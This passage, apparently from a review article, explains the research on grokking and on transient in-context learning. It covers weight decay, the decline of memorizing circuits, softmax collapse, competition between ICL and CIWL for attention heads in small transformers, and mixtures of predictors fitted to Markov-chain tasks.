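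*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) offers a more general theory that doesn't require two separate circuits. It proves that training with very weak decay has two phases. The network first fits the data almost as if there were no decay. Over a time proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the decay strength, it then drifts toward a smaller norm while continuing to fit the data. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) illustrates this with a model whose three weights must add up to 3 to fit its one training example. Training quickly finds some combination that works, then moves slowly to (1, 1, 1), the combination with the smallest norm. Boursier and colleagues' proof assumes that training would converge without decay. Under cross-entropy, it doesn't converge once the network can classify every example correctly, because the logits keep growing.

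*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares backpropagation with several learning rules that do not follow the gradient, including feedback alignment, which sends errors backward through fixed random weights. Networks trained with feedback alignment fitted the training data but had almost no success on test data after 15,000 epochs. Across nine configurations, the amount of weight norm left in directions that don't affect the training outputs completely separated the networks that grokked from those that didn't. This supports the idea that, for grokking to occur, weight decay must be able to remove norm that the training predictions don't need, though some of that norm may not belong to memorization.

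### Other roles for weight decay

Some researchers accept that weight decay helps networks grok but reject efficiency as the reason. According to *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025), weight decay mainly prevents floating-point errors and stops the network from lowering its loss by scaling up its existing logits. Both effects could keep a network learning after it has memorized the data, but they don't obviously explain ungrokking, in which a network that has already learned the rule loses it because the training set shrinks.

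Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) argue in *When Data Falls Short* that their results refute explanations based on weight decay or falling norm. They trained transformers to match the output probabilities of a network that had already grokked addition or subtraction with a different modulus. The transformers generalized without weight decay, and while their norm increased, from only 20% of the possible pairs, which is too few for ordinary training to succeed. This shows that decay is not always necessary. The experiment tests the critical dataset size less directly, because the grokked network's probabilities add information about the operation and change what the transformers have to fit.

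Varma and colleagues call the reliance on weight decay the biggest limitation of their explanation, since networks sometimes grok without it. They suggest that other biases of gradient descent also favor the rule. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, found that penalties favoring sparse or low-rank weights can also produce grokking. They also found that the ordinary weight norm often grows while a network trained without weight decay generalizes. Explaining why training favors one circuit over another may therefore require a measure other than squared norm.

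Some late losses of a general rule have causes other than a change in relative efficiency. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes networks that generalized and then lost the ability after about 10 million steps, with the original dataset and no weight decay. Ungrokking can't explain this collapse because it requires both a smaller dataset and some regularization.

The simulation assumes that the circuits have separate parameters and interact only at the logits, which Varma called "completely unrealistic" on AXRP. Much of a memorizing network's norm lies in weights that are also large after it generalizes, far more than chance would produce. Varma thought the real process might be closer to one circuit cannibalizing the other. If so, the rule could weaken memorization by changing weights that both circuits use, as well as by reducing the error that maintains it.

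## Measured decay of early circuits in parity and modular addition

Varma and colleagues relied mainly on a simulation and on trained networks examined at the end of a run. Two other experiments tracked separate parts of a real network throughout training, and in both the early solution shrank under weight decay. It is less clear whether the early solution also shrinks in networks that grok without weight decay.

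### Neurons that die out in sparse parity

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons on strings of 40 entries, each +1 or −1. The label was the product of the entries at three fixed positions, which the network had to discover from 1,000 examples. Each network soon fitted the training set but did no better than chance on new strings, and only much later generalized perfectly.

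To find the neurons that controlled the predictions, the researchers removed neurons one by one, starting with those that had the smallest incoming weights, and kept the smallest group that still gave the same answers as the full network. Before the network generalized, this group was dense, which is the fast solution. Afterwards it was the sparse, slow solution, smaller by orders of magnitude, with six neurons in three runs and eight in the other two. Eight neurons are enough to recognize each of the eight combinations that three entries can form, and the researchers also found a construction that needs only six.

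The neurons that eventually formed the sparse group had about the same average norm as the rest until slightly before generalization. Their norm then grew rapidly while the other neurons slowly decayed. Some divergence was inevitable because the researchers had chosen the group for its large final weights. The neurons that dominated when training accuracy first passed 98% provide better evidence. They grew slightly before generalization and then, in the paper's words, "die out". Most neurons in the layer ended near zero. The results were similar with a tenth of the weight decay and with a product of four entries.

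This fall in norm is good evidence of suppression, since a neuron with tiny weights can add very little to the output. The paper's other measurements are weaker evidence. For example, after generalization the network without its sparse group agreed less with the full network on test strings, but an intact early solution would also have disagreed once the full network had switched to the right answers. The controlling group could also become small just because a few neurons grew large enough to outweigh the others.

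Merrill and colleagues trained with hinge loss, which makes the coupling unusually simple. If m is the network's output multiplied by the correct label, the loss on an example is max(0, 1 − m). An example has no gradient once m exceeds 1, so when m exceeds 1 on every training example, only weight decay acts. Decay then shrinks all the neurons until m falls below 1 on some examples, whose gradients then oppose the decay. On those examples m therefore stays close to 1, and each unit that the sparse group adds to m lets decay remove about one unit of the dense network's contribution. Under cross-entropy, decay removes less than one unit for each unit added.

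The early network was probably doing more than memorizing. Merrill and colleagues also trained transformers on modular arithmetic. Before grokking, these networks solved some unseen additions but almost no unseen divisions. Their accuracy on addition matched the share of test pairs whose reversed version was in the training set, so the fast solution had apparently learned that a + b equals b + a.

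### Three phases in modular addition

Nanda and colleagues could separate the two solutions more directly because they had worked out the general algorithm for addition modulo 113. The network represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles. It then scores each possible answer c by the cosine of a multiple of a + b − c, which is largest when c is correct. With only one frequency, which sets the multiple, some wrong answers score almost as high as the correct one. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 of the maximum, but at frequency 35 the same answer scores −0.990. The network examined in most detail added up the scores from five frequencies, which made the correct answer's total clearly the highest.

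Restricted loss, computed with only these key frequencies, falls as the algorithm improves, while excluded loss, computed without them, rises as memorization weakens. Nanda and colleagues used these measures to divide training into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Begins to fall | Stays high |
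| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

"Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability" suggests that the network memorizes until the gradient toward further memorization balances weight decay. The sum of squared weights then falls smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup. Four other runs went through the same phases. All five finished memorizing by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times.

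The general circuit forms well before the network generalizes. During that interval, deleting everything except the key frequencies improves accuracy, so the algorithm already works but the memorized output still causes errors on unseen pairs. Test loss drops suddenly when this interference is removed. The general circuit's growth and the memorizing circuit's removal are therefore separate events, although they overlap. Excluded loss starts to rise when the general circuit begins to form, which means memorization is already weakening while the algorithm grows.

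The timing also suggests that the residual error kept supporting memorization. With this run's learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 1, a weight that receives no gradient shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 1,000 epochs, or about 3,000-fold over the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation. But memorization weakened gradually over that period and still affected test predictions at the end, as the logit budget predicts.

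Little of the remainder was left in the final network. Deleting every frequency except the key ones lowered the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.7 × 10⁻⁷. If the effect were the same on every input, the remainder would reduce the correct label's lead of roughly 15 to 20 logits by only about 1.2.

When Nanda and colleagues trained without weight decay, the network did not grok and excluded loss did not rise. Memorization persisted, as expected, but the general circuit apparently never formed, so this comparison can't show whether decay would have weakened memorization without a general circuit to replace it. Dropout also produced grokking in all three runs at two of the three rates tested. A penalty on the absolute values of the weights did not produce grokking, although Notsawo and colleagues obtained it with such a penalty in a different type of network.

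Weight decay seems to matter less once a network has generalized. In *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026), the accuracy of a network that had already grokked a bracket-matching task fell by only 0.009 when training continued without weight decay.

### How general is the need for decay?

Several newer experiments agree that networks trained with cross-entropy rarely grok without regularization. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, none of five networks trained without decay on addition modulo 31 generalized within 15,000 epochs, while every run with a decay of up to 0.003 did. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) reports the time that networks learning modular addition and multiplication together took to grok:

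| Weight decay | Steps until addition generalized | Decay × steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13,333 | 13,333 |
| 0.5 | 16,267 | 8,134 |
| 0.3 | 28,467 | 8,540 |
| 0.2 | 45,167 | 9,033 |
| 0.1 | 97,967 | 9,797 |
| 0 | Never within the run | – |

At weight decays of 0.5 and below, the time to generalize is almost inversely proportional to the decay. So a network with no weight decay might still generalize, but too slowly for anyone to observe. *Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of about 10¹⁰⁰ steps for plain gradient descent with cross-entropy.

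Most of the exceptions use squared loss. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) describes a two-layer network that groks under plain gradient descent with no explicit regularization, though regularization makes it grok sooner and with less data. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, also found grokking without explicit regularization in a two-layer network that learned addition from 90% of the possible pairs. Its total weight norm rose during training.

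Kumar and colleagues measured accuracy, loss and total norm in their modular-arithmetic example, but these measurements can't distinguish a suppressed memorizing circuit from an outgrown one. A rising total norm doesn't show that memorization survived, because the norm could rise while the memorizing circuit shrinks if the general circuit grows enough.

### An early solution that shrinks without decay

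Kumar and colleagues propose that a network groks when it first fits the training set lazily, with features that suit the task badly, and only later learns better ones. In lazy training, the weights change so little that the network's internal features hardly change, and it behaves like a linear model built on its random initial features. In rich training, the features adapt to the task.

They tested this by multiplying the network's output by a constant, α. A large α makes training lazier, because small changes in the weights change the output a lot. Raising α lengthened the delay before generalization, and lowering it removed the delay. Changing α also changed the delay in Nanda and colleagues' transformer, which uses cross-entropy and weight decay. These experiments show what controls the delay, but not what happens to the early solution.

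A simpler task does show it. The target is a purely quadratic function of the input x, ½(b·x)², where b is a fixed vector. Each hidden neuron computes a linear term plus a smaller quadratic one, so the whole network has the form:

f(x) = α·w̄·x + ½·α·ε·xᵀMx

Here w̄ is the average of the neurons' weight vectors, M is the average of their outer products, and ε sets the size of the quadratic term. The test error splits into three parts. Two depend on how well M matches the target. The third is α²·|w̄|²/D, where D is the number of inputs. It equals the mean square of the network's linear output, so it directly measures the linear component's contribution.

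The target has no linear component, but a linear function can fit part of a finite training set by chance. Under plain gradient descent with squared loss and no weight decay, the linear part grew first and raised the test error. After about 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, the quadratic part began to align with the target, and the linear part shrank. In this run the fast solution was suppressed even though the total weight norm increased.

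The two-equation model predicts this under squared loss when the early solution makes some errors on the training data and the later one is exactly right. The result may therefore not apply to networks that memorize their training set completely or are trained with cross-entropy.

### Rounding errors and cross-entropy

*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* explains why cross-entropy usually fails without weight decay. The network keeps scaling up its logits after fitting the training set. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, once the correct logit leads the others by more than about 16, the computer rounds their contribution to the softmax total to zero. The gradient on the correct label then becomes exactly zero and learning stalls, which the paper calls softmax collapse. In some runs without decay, the network had begun to generalize but stopped when the collapse set in. Computing the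 softmax in 64-bit arithmetic postponed the collapse and let test accuracy rise further.

The paper's remedy, StableMax, replaces the exponential in softmax with a function that grows much more slowly. For a logit z, this function equals z + 1 when z ≥ 0 and 1/(1 − z) when z < 0. If the correct logit is 20 and the other 112 are −20, StableMax still gives the wrong labels a total probability of 0.20, compared with about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ under softmax, so a large error remains to drive learning. With StableMax, networks grokked addition modulo 113 without regularization while their total norm rose substantially.

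Total norm again does not show what happened to memorization, so these experiments do not establish that it declined. In a model with two separate circuits, StableMax, like softmax, would never weaken a memorizing circuit that raises only the correct label's logit, so the general circuit could only outgrow it. Real circuits share weights, so the outcome might differ.

The same paper introduces an optimizer that removes the part of each update pointing along the current weights, which prevents the network from scaling them up. A transformer trained this way on subtraction reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without first overfitting. This suggests that scaling up the logits causes much of the delay in grokking. Because that run had no early memorizing phase, it provides no evidence about how a network loses one.

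Some networks grok with ordinary cross-entropy and no weight decay, through repeated spikes in the training loss known as slingshots. Liu and colleagues trace these to the same rounding problem. The gradient on the correct label rounds to zero while tiny gradients on the wrong labels remain, which makes the last layer's weights and inputs grow exponentially. Eventually the correct label's gradient reappears on some examples. The Adam optimizer, which has scaled up its steps to suit tiny gradients, then makes an update typically about 50 times as large as the previous one. Calculating the loss alone in 64-bit arithmetic is enough to eliminate the spikes.

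Each spike returns the training loss to the level of random guessing, so the network briefly loses its memorized answers as well. In modular division, test accuracy stepped up at every spike. A spike may help the general circuit by restoring the error that memorization removed, but Liu and colleagues did not track the two circuits separately. Slingshots are also unnecessary with weight decay, since many of Nanda and colleagues' one-layer networks grokked without them.

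### Networks that keep both circuits

In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer networks on modular addition with squared loss, after replacing some of the training labels with random ones. The general rule can't produce the random labels, so the network has to memorize them. When the training set contained half of all pairs and 35% of its labels were corrupted, unregularized networks reached nearly 100% accuracy on both the training and test sets.

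The weights of neurons that follow the general rule form a regular wave, which makes these neurons easy to identify. When the researchers deleted the least wave-like neurons, accuracy on the corrupted examples fell but test accuracy stayed high. Deleting the most wave-like neurons had the opposite effect. The network had therefore kept both solutions, in largely separate groups of neurons.

With weight decay added, the network first reached high accuracy on both sets, then stopped reproducing the corrupted labels and gave the true sums instead. Training accuracy fell to about 65%, and almost all the memorizing neurons had become wave-like. Batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's output, also suppressed the early circuit but didn't remove it. The memorizing neurons remained, and the network learned to turn their output down.

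The network always needs memorization to fit the corrupted labels, so the survival of memorization here doesn't prove that it would survive on clean data. The two-equation model predicts that memorization would survive there if it fitted every clean example exactly. Leftover memorization might also make generalization less stable. The late collapse described in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* did not occur when the same setup had a decay of 0.01, but it is unknown whether the original memorized solution caused the collapse.

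## Two strategies that need the same attention heads

Transformers can lose in-context learning (ICL) even without weight decay, which Nguyen and Reddy's model cannot explain. In 2025, Singh and colleagues looked for another cause in a network small enough to analyze in detail. They found that ICL and the strategy that replaces it use the same second-layer attention heads but require the first-layer heads to do different things.

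ICL is again the fast solution, and the slow one is a hybrid called context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL). The network stores the label of every character in its weights, as in ordinary in-weights learning (IWL), but it can output that label only if the label also appears in the context.

### One task, four tests

The network has two layers of eight attention heads each and no multi-layer perceptrons. It learns to label handwritten characters from 12,800 classes of 20 images each. Most classes are flipped or rotated versions of real characters. Each training sequence shows two labelled characters and then a query from the same class as one of them. As in the 2023 experiments, the network can either copy the matching character's label or recall it. The researchers trained with the Adam optimizer and mention no weight decay.

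They followed the strategies through training with four kinds of test sequence:

| Test | What the context contains | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|
| ICL | A character of the query's class and another, labelled 0 and 1 | The network copies the label of the matching character |
| IWL | Two characters of other classes, without the query's label | The network recalls the label unaided |
| CIWL | Two characters of other classes, one of them wrongly carrying the query's label | The network recalls the label when it is in view |
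| Flip | A character of the query's class and another, with their usual labels swapped | ICL outweighs CIWL |

On the ICL, CIWL and Flip tests, they compared only the network's scores for the two labels in the context, so guessing gives 50%.

The CIWL test came out of an anomaly in earlier work. Singh (2025) recounts in *Learning dynamics of emergent in-context learning in transformers* that 12-layer networks still scored poorly on the IWL test after long training. In hindsight this made sense, because the correct label was in the context of every training sequence and the networks never had to recall it unaided. The small network also scored poorly on the IWL test, with a final accuracy of 0.08%, compared with 0.008% for guessing among all the labels. It reached 98.7% on the CIWL test.

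ICL and CIWL coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences. During that time the Flip score fell from a peak, where ICL controlled the answer, toward 0, where CIWL did. Either a weaker ICL or a stronger CIWL could have caused this fall.

Of the four tests, only the ICL test can distinguish ICL being suppressed from ICL being overridden by CIWL, because CIWL has no stored answer on that test. ICL disappeared there too, so the copying itself had probably weakened. The network's internal workings provide firmer evidence.

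### How one circuit turns into the other

The ICL circuit is an ordinary induction head. Its first-layer heads add information about the preceding character to each label, and its second-layer heads copy the label whose preceding character best matches the query.

For CIWL, the second layer does almost exactly the same thing but with a different record, because the first-layer heads at each label now attend to the label itself. Singh and colleagues believe these heads convert the label into something like a typical image of its class, which the second layer can compare with the query. They could not verify this directly, partly because the network seems to store its 12,800 associations in overlapping form across all the heads.

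They did verify the other parts. When they set a second-layer head's attention by hand, the network's accuracy rose steadily with the attention given to the correct label, so these heads do copy what they attend to. They also tested how the second layer uses the first layer's output by removing that output from one of the second-layer heads' inputs at a time. Removing it from the keys, which the heads match against the query, cut the score on the CIWL test from 98.7% to 57.5%, and removing it from the values, which the heads copy, cut the score to 59.3%. Removing the first layer's direct effect on the network's output made almost no difference.

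This dependence on the first layer is odd, because a one-layer network learned CIWL just as well. The two-layer network uses a more complex circuit than the task requires, probably because its CIWL circuit is made of parts that ICL also uses.

The two strategies compete for the attention heads in the first layer. A head's attention weights sum to one, and at a label token most of that attention goes either to the previous character or to the label itself. A head that gives 90% of its attention to the label can give at most 10% to the character, so it can't serve both strategies fully. As the heads attended more to the labels, the records that ICL needs shrank, so ICL was suppressed rather than merely outgrown.

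### Swapping layers between checkpoints

Two experiments with saved copies of the network confirm that the change is in its first half. In one, Singh and colleagues combined the second layer and output weights from the end of training with the embeddings and first layer from each earlier checkpoint. For checkpoints after the initial plateau, these hybrids scored nearly the same on every test as the original network had at that checkpoint. The final second layer could therefore still perform ICL when paired with a first layer from the right period, even though the fully trained network no longer showed any.

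In the other experiment, they froze the first half of the network (the embeddings and first layer) at one checkpoint and took the rest from later checkpoints. The network's behavior stayed as it was when the first half was frozen. If a separate CIWL circuit had grown until it outweighed an intact ICL circuit, it would have had to grow in the first half too. But the attention patterns there show the heads attending less to the previous character, so growth alone can't explain the change. The swaps don't separate the effect of the heads from that of the embeddings, so changes in the embeddings may also have contributed.

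Some heads in larger models also change roles during training. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, studied 12 language models and compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction makes the more complex function-vector mechanism easier to learn. The parallel with the small network is loose, because its second-layer heads keep doing the same job and only their input changes.

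### Why the heads don't divide the work

The limit on attention applies separately to each of the first layer's eight heads, so some could have kept recording characters while the others switched to labels. The limit explains why a single head must trade one strategy for the other, but not why ICL ended up with hardly any heads.

One experiment is mild evidence against a simple shortage of heads. At the peak of ICL, three first-layer heads supplied the records it needed, and disabling them reduced ICL to chance. Singh and colleagues then retrained the network from the same starting weights with those three heads disabled throughout. ICL formed slightly later, using other heads, and faded a little more slowly. If a shortage of heads caused the fading, ICL would probably have faded sooner with only five heads to share, although losing three heads may also have held CIWL back.

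The researchers suggest that ICL has the harder matching problem because it compares the query with a particular image from the context, which varies from sequence to sequence, whereas CIWL compares it with something fixed. A simplified calculation, not in their paper, shows how this could push attention away from the characters altogether.

Suppose that every image equals the average of its class plus some independent variation, whose mean square is s². Let the first layer give a fraction p of its attention to the character and 1 − p to the label, and suppose that the label supplies the class average exactly. The record is then the class average plus p times the variation of the context image, and its average squared distance from the query is:

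s²·(1 + p²)

This is smallest at p = 0. Once the network has learned what a typical member of the class looks like, using the context image only adds noise. Before it has learned these averages, the context image is the better guide. One would therefore expect the network to move gradually from ICL to CIWL as the stored averages improve.

The preference for p = 0 does not depend on attention summing to one. If separate heads supplied the two records, both would still reach the same residual stream, and the second layer would still match more accurately without the noisy record. This limit on each head may make the switch faster or more complete, but the two strategies could be coupled mainly through the comparison they share in the second layer. Giving each strategy its own first-layer heads would help decide between these possibilities, but Singh and colleagues report no such experiment.

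The two strategies may compete for internal representations as well as attention. *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding* (2026) found that models were better at ICL when their representations clearly separated different contexts, and better at IWL when their representations separated individual samples. Using a single representation for both required a trade-off. This evidence is a correlation across models, so it is weaker than the evidence from the layer swaps.

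A more general objection, from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), is that ICL also fades in networks that never form induction heads, such as a one-layer transformer trained on a task about drawing balls from urns. Competition over first-layer heads that feed a second layer can't occur in that network, because it has no second layer. Such competition is well supported as the cause in Singh and colleagues' network, but it can't be the cause of every case.

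### How the slow solution helps the fast one

If CIWL is better in the long run, it is not obvious why the network learns ICL at all. Singh and colleagues first tested whether ICL is simply easy to learn. They gave the classes new labels in every sequence, so that recalling a label was useless and only ICL could work. The loss then stayed on a long plateau at log 2 (about 0.69), according to their conference slides, which is the loss from guessing between the two labels in the context. ICL therefore formed more easily on the ordinary data, where recalling labels could also work.

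The likely reason is that an induction head is useful only once both of its layers work. On ordinary data, CIWL can also reduce the loss using the same second layer, so that layer can start to develop before ICL works. To test this, the researchers fixed the second layer and output weights at their values from the end of an ordinary run. When they trained the rest of the network on the ICL-only data, ICL formed quickly.

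Those weights came from a network that had used ICL earlier, so they might have kept something from that period. To rule this out, the researchers trained a network on sequences that only CIWL could solve and took its second-layer weights from various points in training. Weights from between about 10 million and 32 million sequences let ICL form on the ICL-only data, but earlier and later weights did not. The early ones had presumably not developed enough, and the researchers think the late ones had specialized too far. In an ordinary run, by contrast, even the final second layer could support ICL, perhaps because the training data had always allowed both strategies.

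On ordinary data, the slow solution also helps ICL only for a limited time. When the researchers switched the CIWL-only network to ordinary sequences early on, ICL appeared and later faded as usual, but when they switched it after CIWL had fully formed, ICL never appeared. By then the network presumably had little error left for ICL to reduce, as in the earlier cases of gradient starvation.

The researchers call this mixture of help and rivalry "coopetition", a game theory term for competitors that also cooperate. Their experiments show that the help comes mainly from the slow solution, CIWL, which makes the fast one, ICL, possible but doesn't need it in return. When they prevented the first-layer heads from attending to the previous token, ICL could not form, yet CIWL developed at almost the same pace as before.

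The two-equation model leaves out this kind of coupling. In that model, when the overlap is positive, any growth in one solution slows the other from the start. Here, the early growth of CIWL speeds up ICL, and its later growth removes ICL.

### A toy loss with the competition built in

Singh and colleagues condensed these findings into a model with four vectors, a, b, c and d. Gradient descent adjusts them to minimize:

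loss = (ICL loss + μ)·(CIWL loss) + α·||a⊗d||²

ICL loss = ||a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c||²

CIWL loss = ||d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c||²

The starred vectors are fixed targets. The symbol ⊗ stands for the array of all products of one entry from each vector, so a strategy works only when all three of its parts are right at the same time. The vector a represents the first layer's attention to the previous character, which is necessary only for ICL, and d represents that layer's attention to the label itself, which is necessary only for CIWL. Both strategies use b and c, which represent the second layer.

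Because the two losses are multiplied, either strategy can solve the task. The constant μ makes CIWL better in the end, because even perfect ICL leaves a loss of μ times the CIWL loss. The last term adds a penalty when a and d are both nonzero. In the simulation, a, b and c had 20 entries each and d had 160, which made CIWL slower to learn. Both μ and α were 0.1. The ICL loss dropped quickly and then rose again as a returned to zero.

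The role of each term is easier to see if b and c have already reached their targets. Let x be the strength of a and y the strength of d, scaled so that 1 means fully learned. The loss becomes:

((1 − x)² + μ)·(1 − y)² + α·x²·y²

Gradient descent then changes x in proportion to:

(1 − x)·(1 − y)² − α·x·y²

The first term pulls ICL toward full strength, and the second pulls it toward zero. If α = 0, only the first term is left. It vanishes as y approaches 1, but it never becomes negative while x is below 1, so nothing removes ICL. The full model behaves the same way. Without the last term, the gradient on a is the CIWL loss multiplied by the gradient of the ICL loss, so it vanishes as CIWL becomes perfect, and ICL would stay where it was.

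The table shows where x would settle if y stayed at a given value.

| CIWL strength y | ICL strength with α = 0 | ICL strength with α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 1 | Stays where it is | 0 |

The toy model therefore assumes the competition rather than deriving it. The researchers added the last term because they had seen the first-layer heads switch, so the model's success in reproducing transience is not independent evidence that competition causes it. The penalty also doesn't strictly rule out keeping both strategies. Increasing b and decreasing a and d in proportion preserves both strategies and reduces the penalty, although the simulation did not reach that solution.

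A small advantage is not always enough for CIWL to replace an established ICL solution. In the simplified version with α = 0.1, it does so only if μ is above about 0.076. At μ = 0.05, ICL settles at 0.97 of its full strength and CIWL at 0.35, even though the loss would be lower with CIWL alone. The published value of μ, 0.1, is slightly above the threshold. The two-equation model had a single final state for any overlap below 1, but here the solution that forms first can persist even when the other is slightly better.

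In the simulation, CIWL briefly got worse just as ICL was nearly complete, then improved again. This led Singh and colleagues back to the transformer, where they found a similar bump in the loss on the CIWL test. They speculate that the growth of ICL temporarily pushes CIWL back, and they take the match as support for the model.

The bump has another possible explanation. In the CIWL test, neither character in the context belongs to the query's class. A strong ICL circuit would still attend to the one that looks more like the query and copy its label, which is wrong half the time. This alone could raise the loss, if the ICL circuit's output temporarily outweighed CIWL's without CIWL itself getting weaker.

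### Training data that keep in-context learning

The toy model also suggested a way to preserve ICL. With μ = 0, CIWL has no advantage in the end, and in the simulations the faster strategy won and persisted. Singh and colleagues therefore looked for training data on which ICL would be no worse than CIWL. They made the matching character in the context the same image as the query, rather than a different image of the same class. Each class still had 20 images with one label, so CIWL was as hard to learn as before.

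ICL then formed and did not fade. The score on the Flip test rose to 1 and stayed there, so the network kept using the context rather than its stored labels. Training used no regularization, and the network still had the same heads and the same two strategies available.

The earlier calculation gives the same result. If the context image is identical to the query, the record contains a share p of the query's own variation, and its average squared distance from the query becomes:

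s²·(1 − p)²

The best choice is now p = 1, with all the attention on the character. A stored class average can't match an exact copy.

The intervention also had an effect in a 12-layer network trained on the longer sequences of the 2023 experiments, with the three characters of the query's class made identical to the query. The Flip score again approached 1 and showed no sign of falling. This result is less conclusive than the small network's because the larger network loses ICL much more slowly. In the comparison run with ordinary images, ICL had begun to decline but had not fully faded when training stopped. The trends clearly differ, but the two runs don't show that ICL would last indefinitely.

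Such long-run claims warrant caution. When the researchers added multi-layer perceptrons to the two-layer network and trained it with five images per class, ICL faded and later came back. They restricted their main analysis to networks without perceptrons because of such reversals.

Exact copies also help in other experiments, though they don't always stop ICL from fading. In *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling*, Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer transformers on the same handwritten characters. Repeating the query image in the context made ICL more accurate and less prone to fade, and a single copy was enough for ICL to form. In a three-layer network with one head per layer, ICL became strong but still faded. The attention from the query to the correct label faded with it, which again suggests suppression.

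Competition for attention should be most severe with one head per layer, so the smaller network's loss of ICL fits the head-sharing account. The training data could also explain the loss. In Bratulić and colleagues' experiments, a tenth of the sequences contained no character of the query's class, and the network could answer those only from stored labels. Even with exact copies, therefore, ICL could not match IWL across the whole training set, and IWL kept an advantage of the kind that μ represents. However, their larger network trained on the same mixture and retained ICL better.

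The ability that survives such training may also be narrower. A network that is always given an exact copy could learn to match identical images without learning which different images belong together. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) reports a related problem in a different in-context task. Repetition within the context made ICL form about four times as fast, but too much repetition led the networks to learn strategies that worked poorly on sequences without it. Bratulić and colleagues' results are more encouraging, since their networks trained on exact copies could also label characters from classes absent from training.

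## Predictors whose weights must sum to one

Some researchers describe a transformer's output as a weighted average of several complete predictions, with weights that sum to one, so when one predictor gains weight, the others must lose some. If the weights were parameters of the network, this constraint would couple the predictors within it. In most of this work, however, researchers fit the weights to the network's output.

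The main test case is a transformer trained on Markov chains, in which each state depends only on the one before. A chain's transition matrix gives the probability of each next state for each current one. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues used chains with ten states. They drew between 4 and 2,048 random transition matrices, kept them fixed, and trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next state in sequences of 512 states, each generated by one of the chains. They then tested the transformer on these chains and on new ones.

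### Four ways to predict the next state

Park and colleagues found that four algorithms account for the network's behavior. Two are inference algorithms, which rely only on the context. The other two are retrieval algorithms, which use the context to estimate which training chain produced it, then apply that chain's stored transition matrix.

| Algorithm | What it counts in the context | What it predicts |
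|---|---|---|
| Single-state inference | How often each state occurs | The same frequencies |
| Pair inference | How often each state follows the current one | The same frequencies |
| Single-state retrieval | How often each state occurs | An average of the training chains, weighted by how well their long-run state frequencies fit the context |
| Pair retrieval | How often each state follows each other state | An average of the training chains, weighted by how well their transitions fit the context |

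Pair inference adds one to every count, so no state gets a probability of zero. If the current state has occurred 20 times before and state B followed it 5 times, B gets a probability of (5 + 1)/(20 + 10), or 0.2. For pair retrieval, if there are only two equally common training chains and the observed transitions are nine times as probable under the first, the prediction is 0.9 times the first chain's transition probabilities plus 0.1 times the second's.

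On familiar chains, pair retrieval is the best of the four because it needs less evidence. Gibson and colleagues compared ideal versions of the predictors for 128 chains. Pair retrieval came close to its best performance after about 100 states, while pair inference took about 10,000 to match it. On new chains, retrieval settles on a wrong matrix, and pair inference does better.

To measure the mixture, Park and colleagues chose the four weights w that minimize the average of:

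(network's probability − Σ w·algorithm's probability)²

They required the weights to be non-negative and sum to one. The fit was almost perfect in every setting. Weights fitted on familiar chains also predicted how the network's error on new chains rose and fell during training, which is good evidence that the mixture describes the network's behavior.

### Which algorithm replaces which

With 64 training chains, the network began with single-state inference and switched abruptly to pair inference around step 600. After about 1,000 steps, weight moved gradually to pair retrieval. Error on familiar chains kept falling while error on new chains rose. Pair inference is therefore the fast solution here, and pair retrieval is the slow one.

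The sequence depends on the number of chains. With 4 chains, the network went from single-state inference to single-state retrieval and then to pair retrieval, without using pair inference. With 2,048, it was still using pair inference when training ended. Pair inference appeared and then faded mainly when there were between 32 and 1,024 chains.

The weights also depend on context length. After long training on 32 chains, the network used pair retrieval on short contexts and single-state inference on longer ones. Its error on new chains therefore rose over the first few states of context and then fell.

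Making the network four times as wide raised the number of chains needed for pair inference 16-fold, to 1,024. Park and colleagues suggest that a wider network learns to retrieve sooner. Singh and colleagues found the opposite in their image-labelling task, where wider networks kept in-context learning for longer. The two results are hard to compare, partly because Park and colleagues gave all their networks the same amount of computation, so the wider ones trained for fewer steps. Reducing the number of states from ten to two also favored retrieval, presumably because the matrices became easier to store. Pair inference then almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains.

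### Loss against complexity

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, by Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, examines why and when the weight moves. They studied three other tasks: estimating the mix of balls in an urn, linear regression, and classification with two labels. In each, the network's behavior lay between that of a memorizing predictor M, which assumes that the training tasks are the only ones possible, and a generalizing predictor G, which allows for any task from the distribution that produced them.

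Wurgaft and colleagues treat training as a process of weighing evidence for the two predictors. With some letters changed, their formula is:

prediction = m·M + (1 − m)·G

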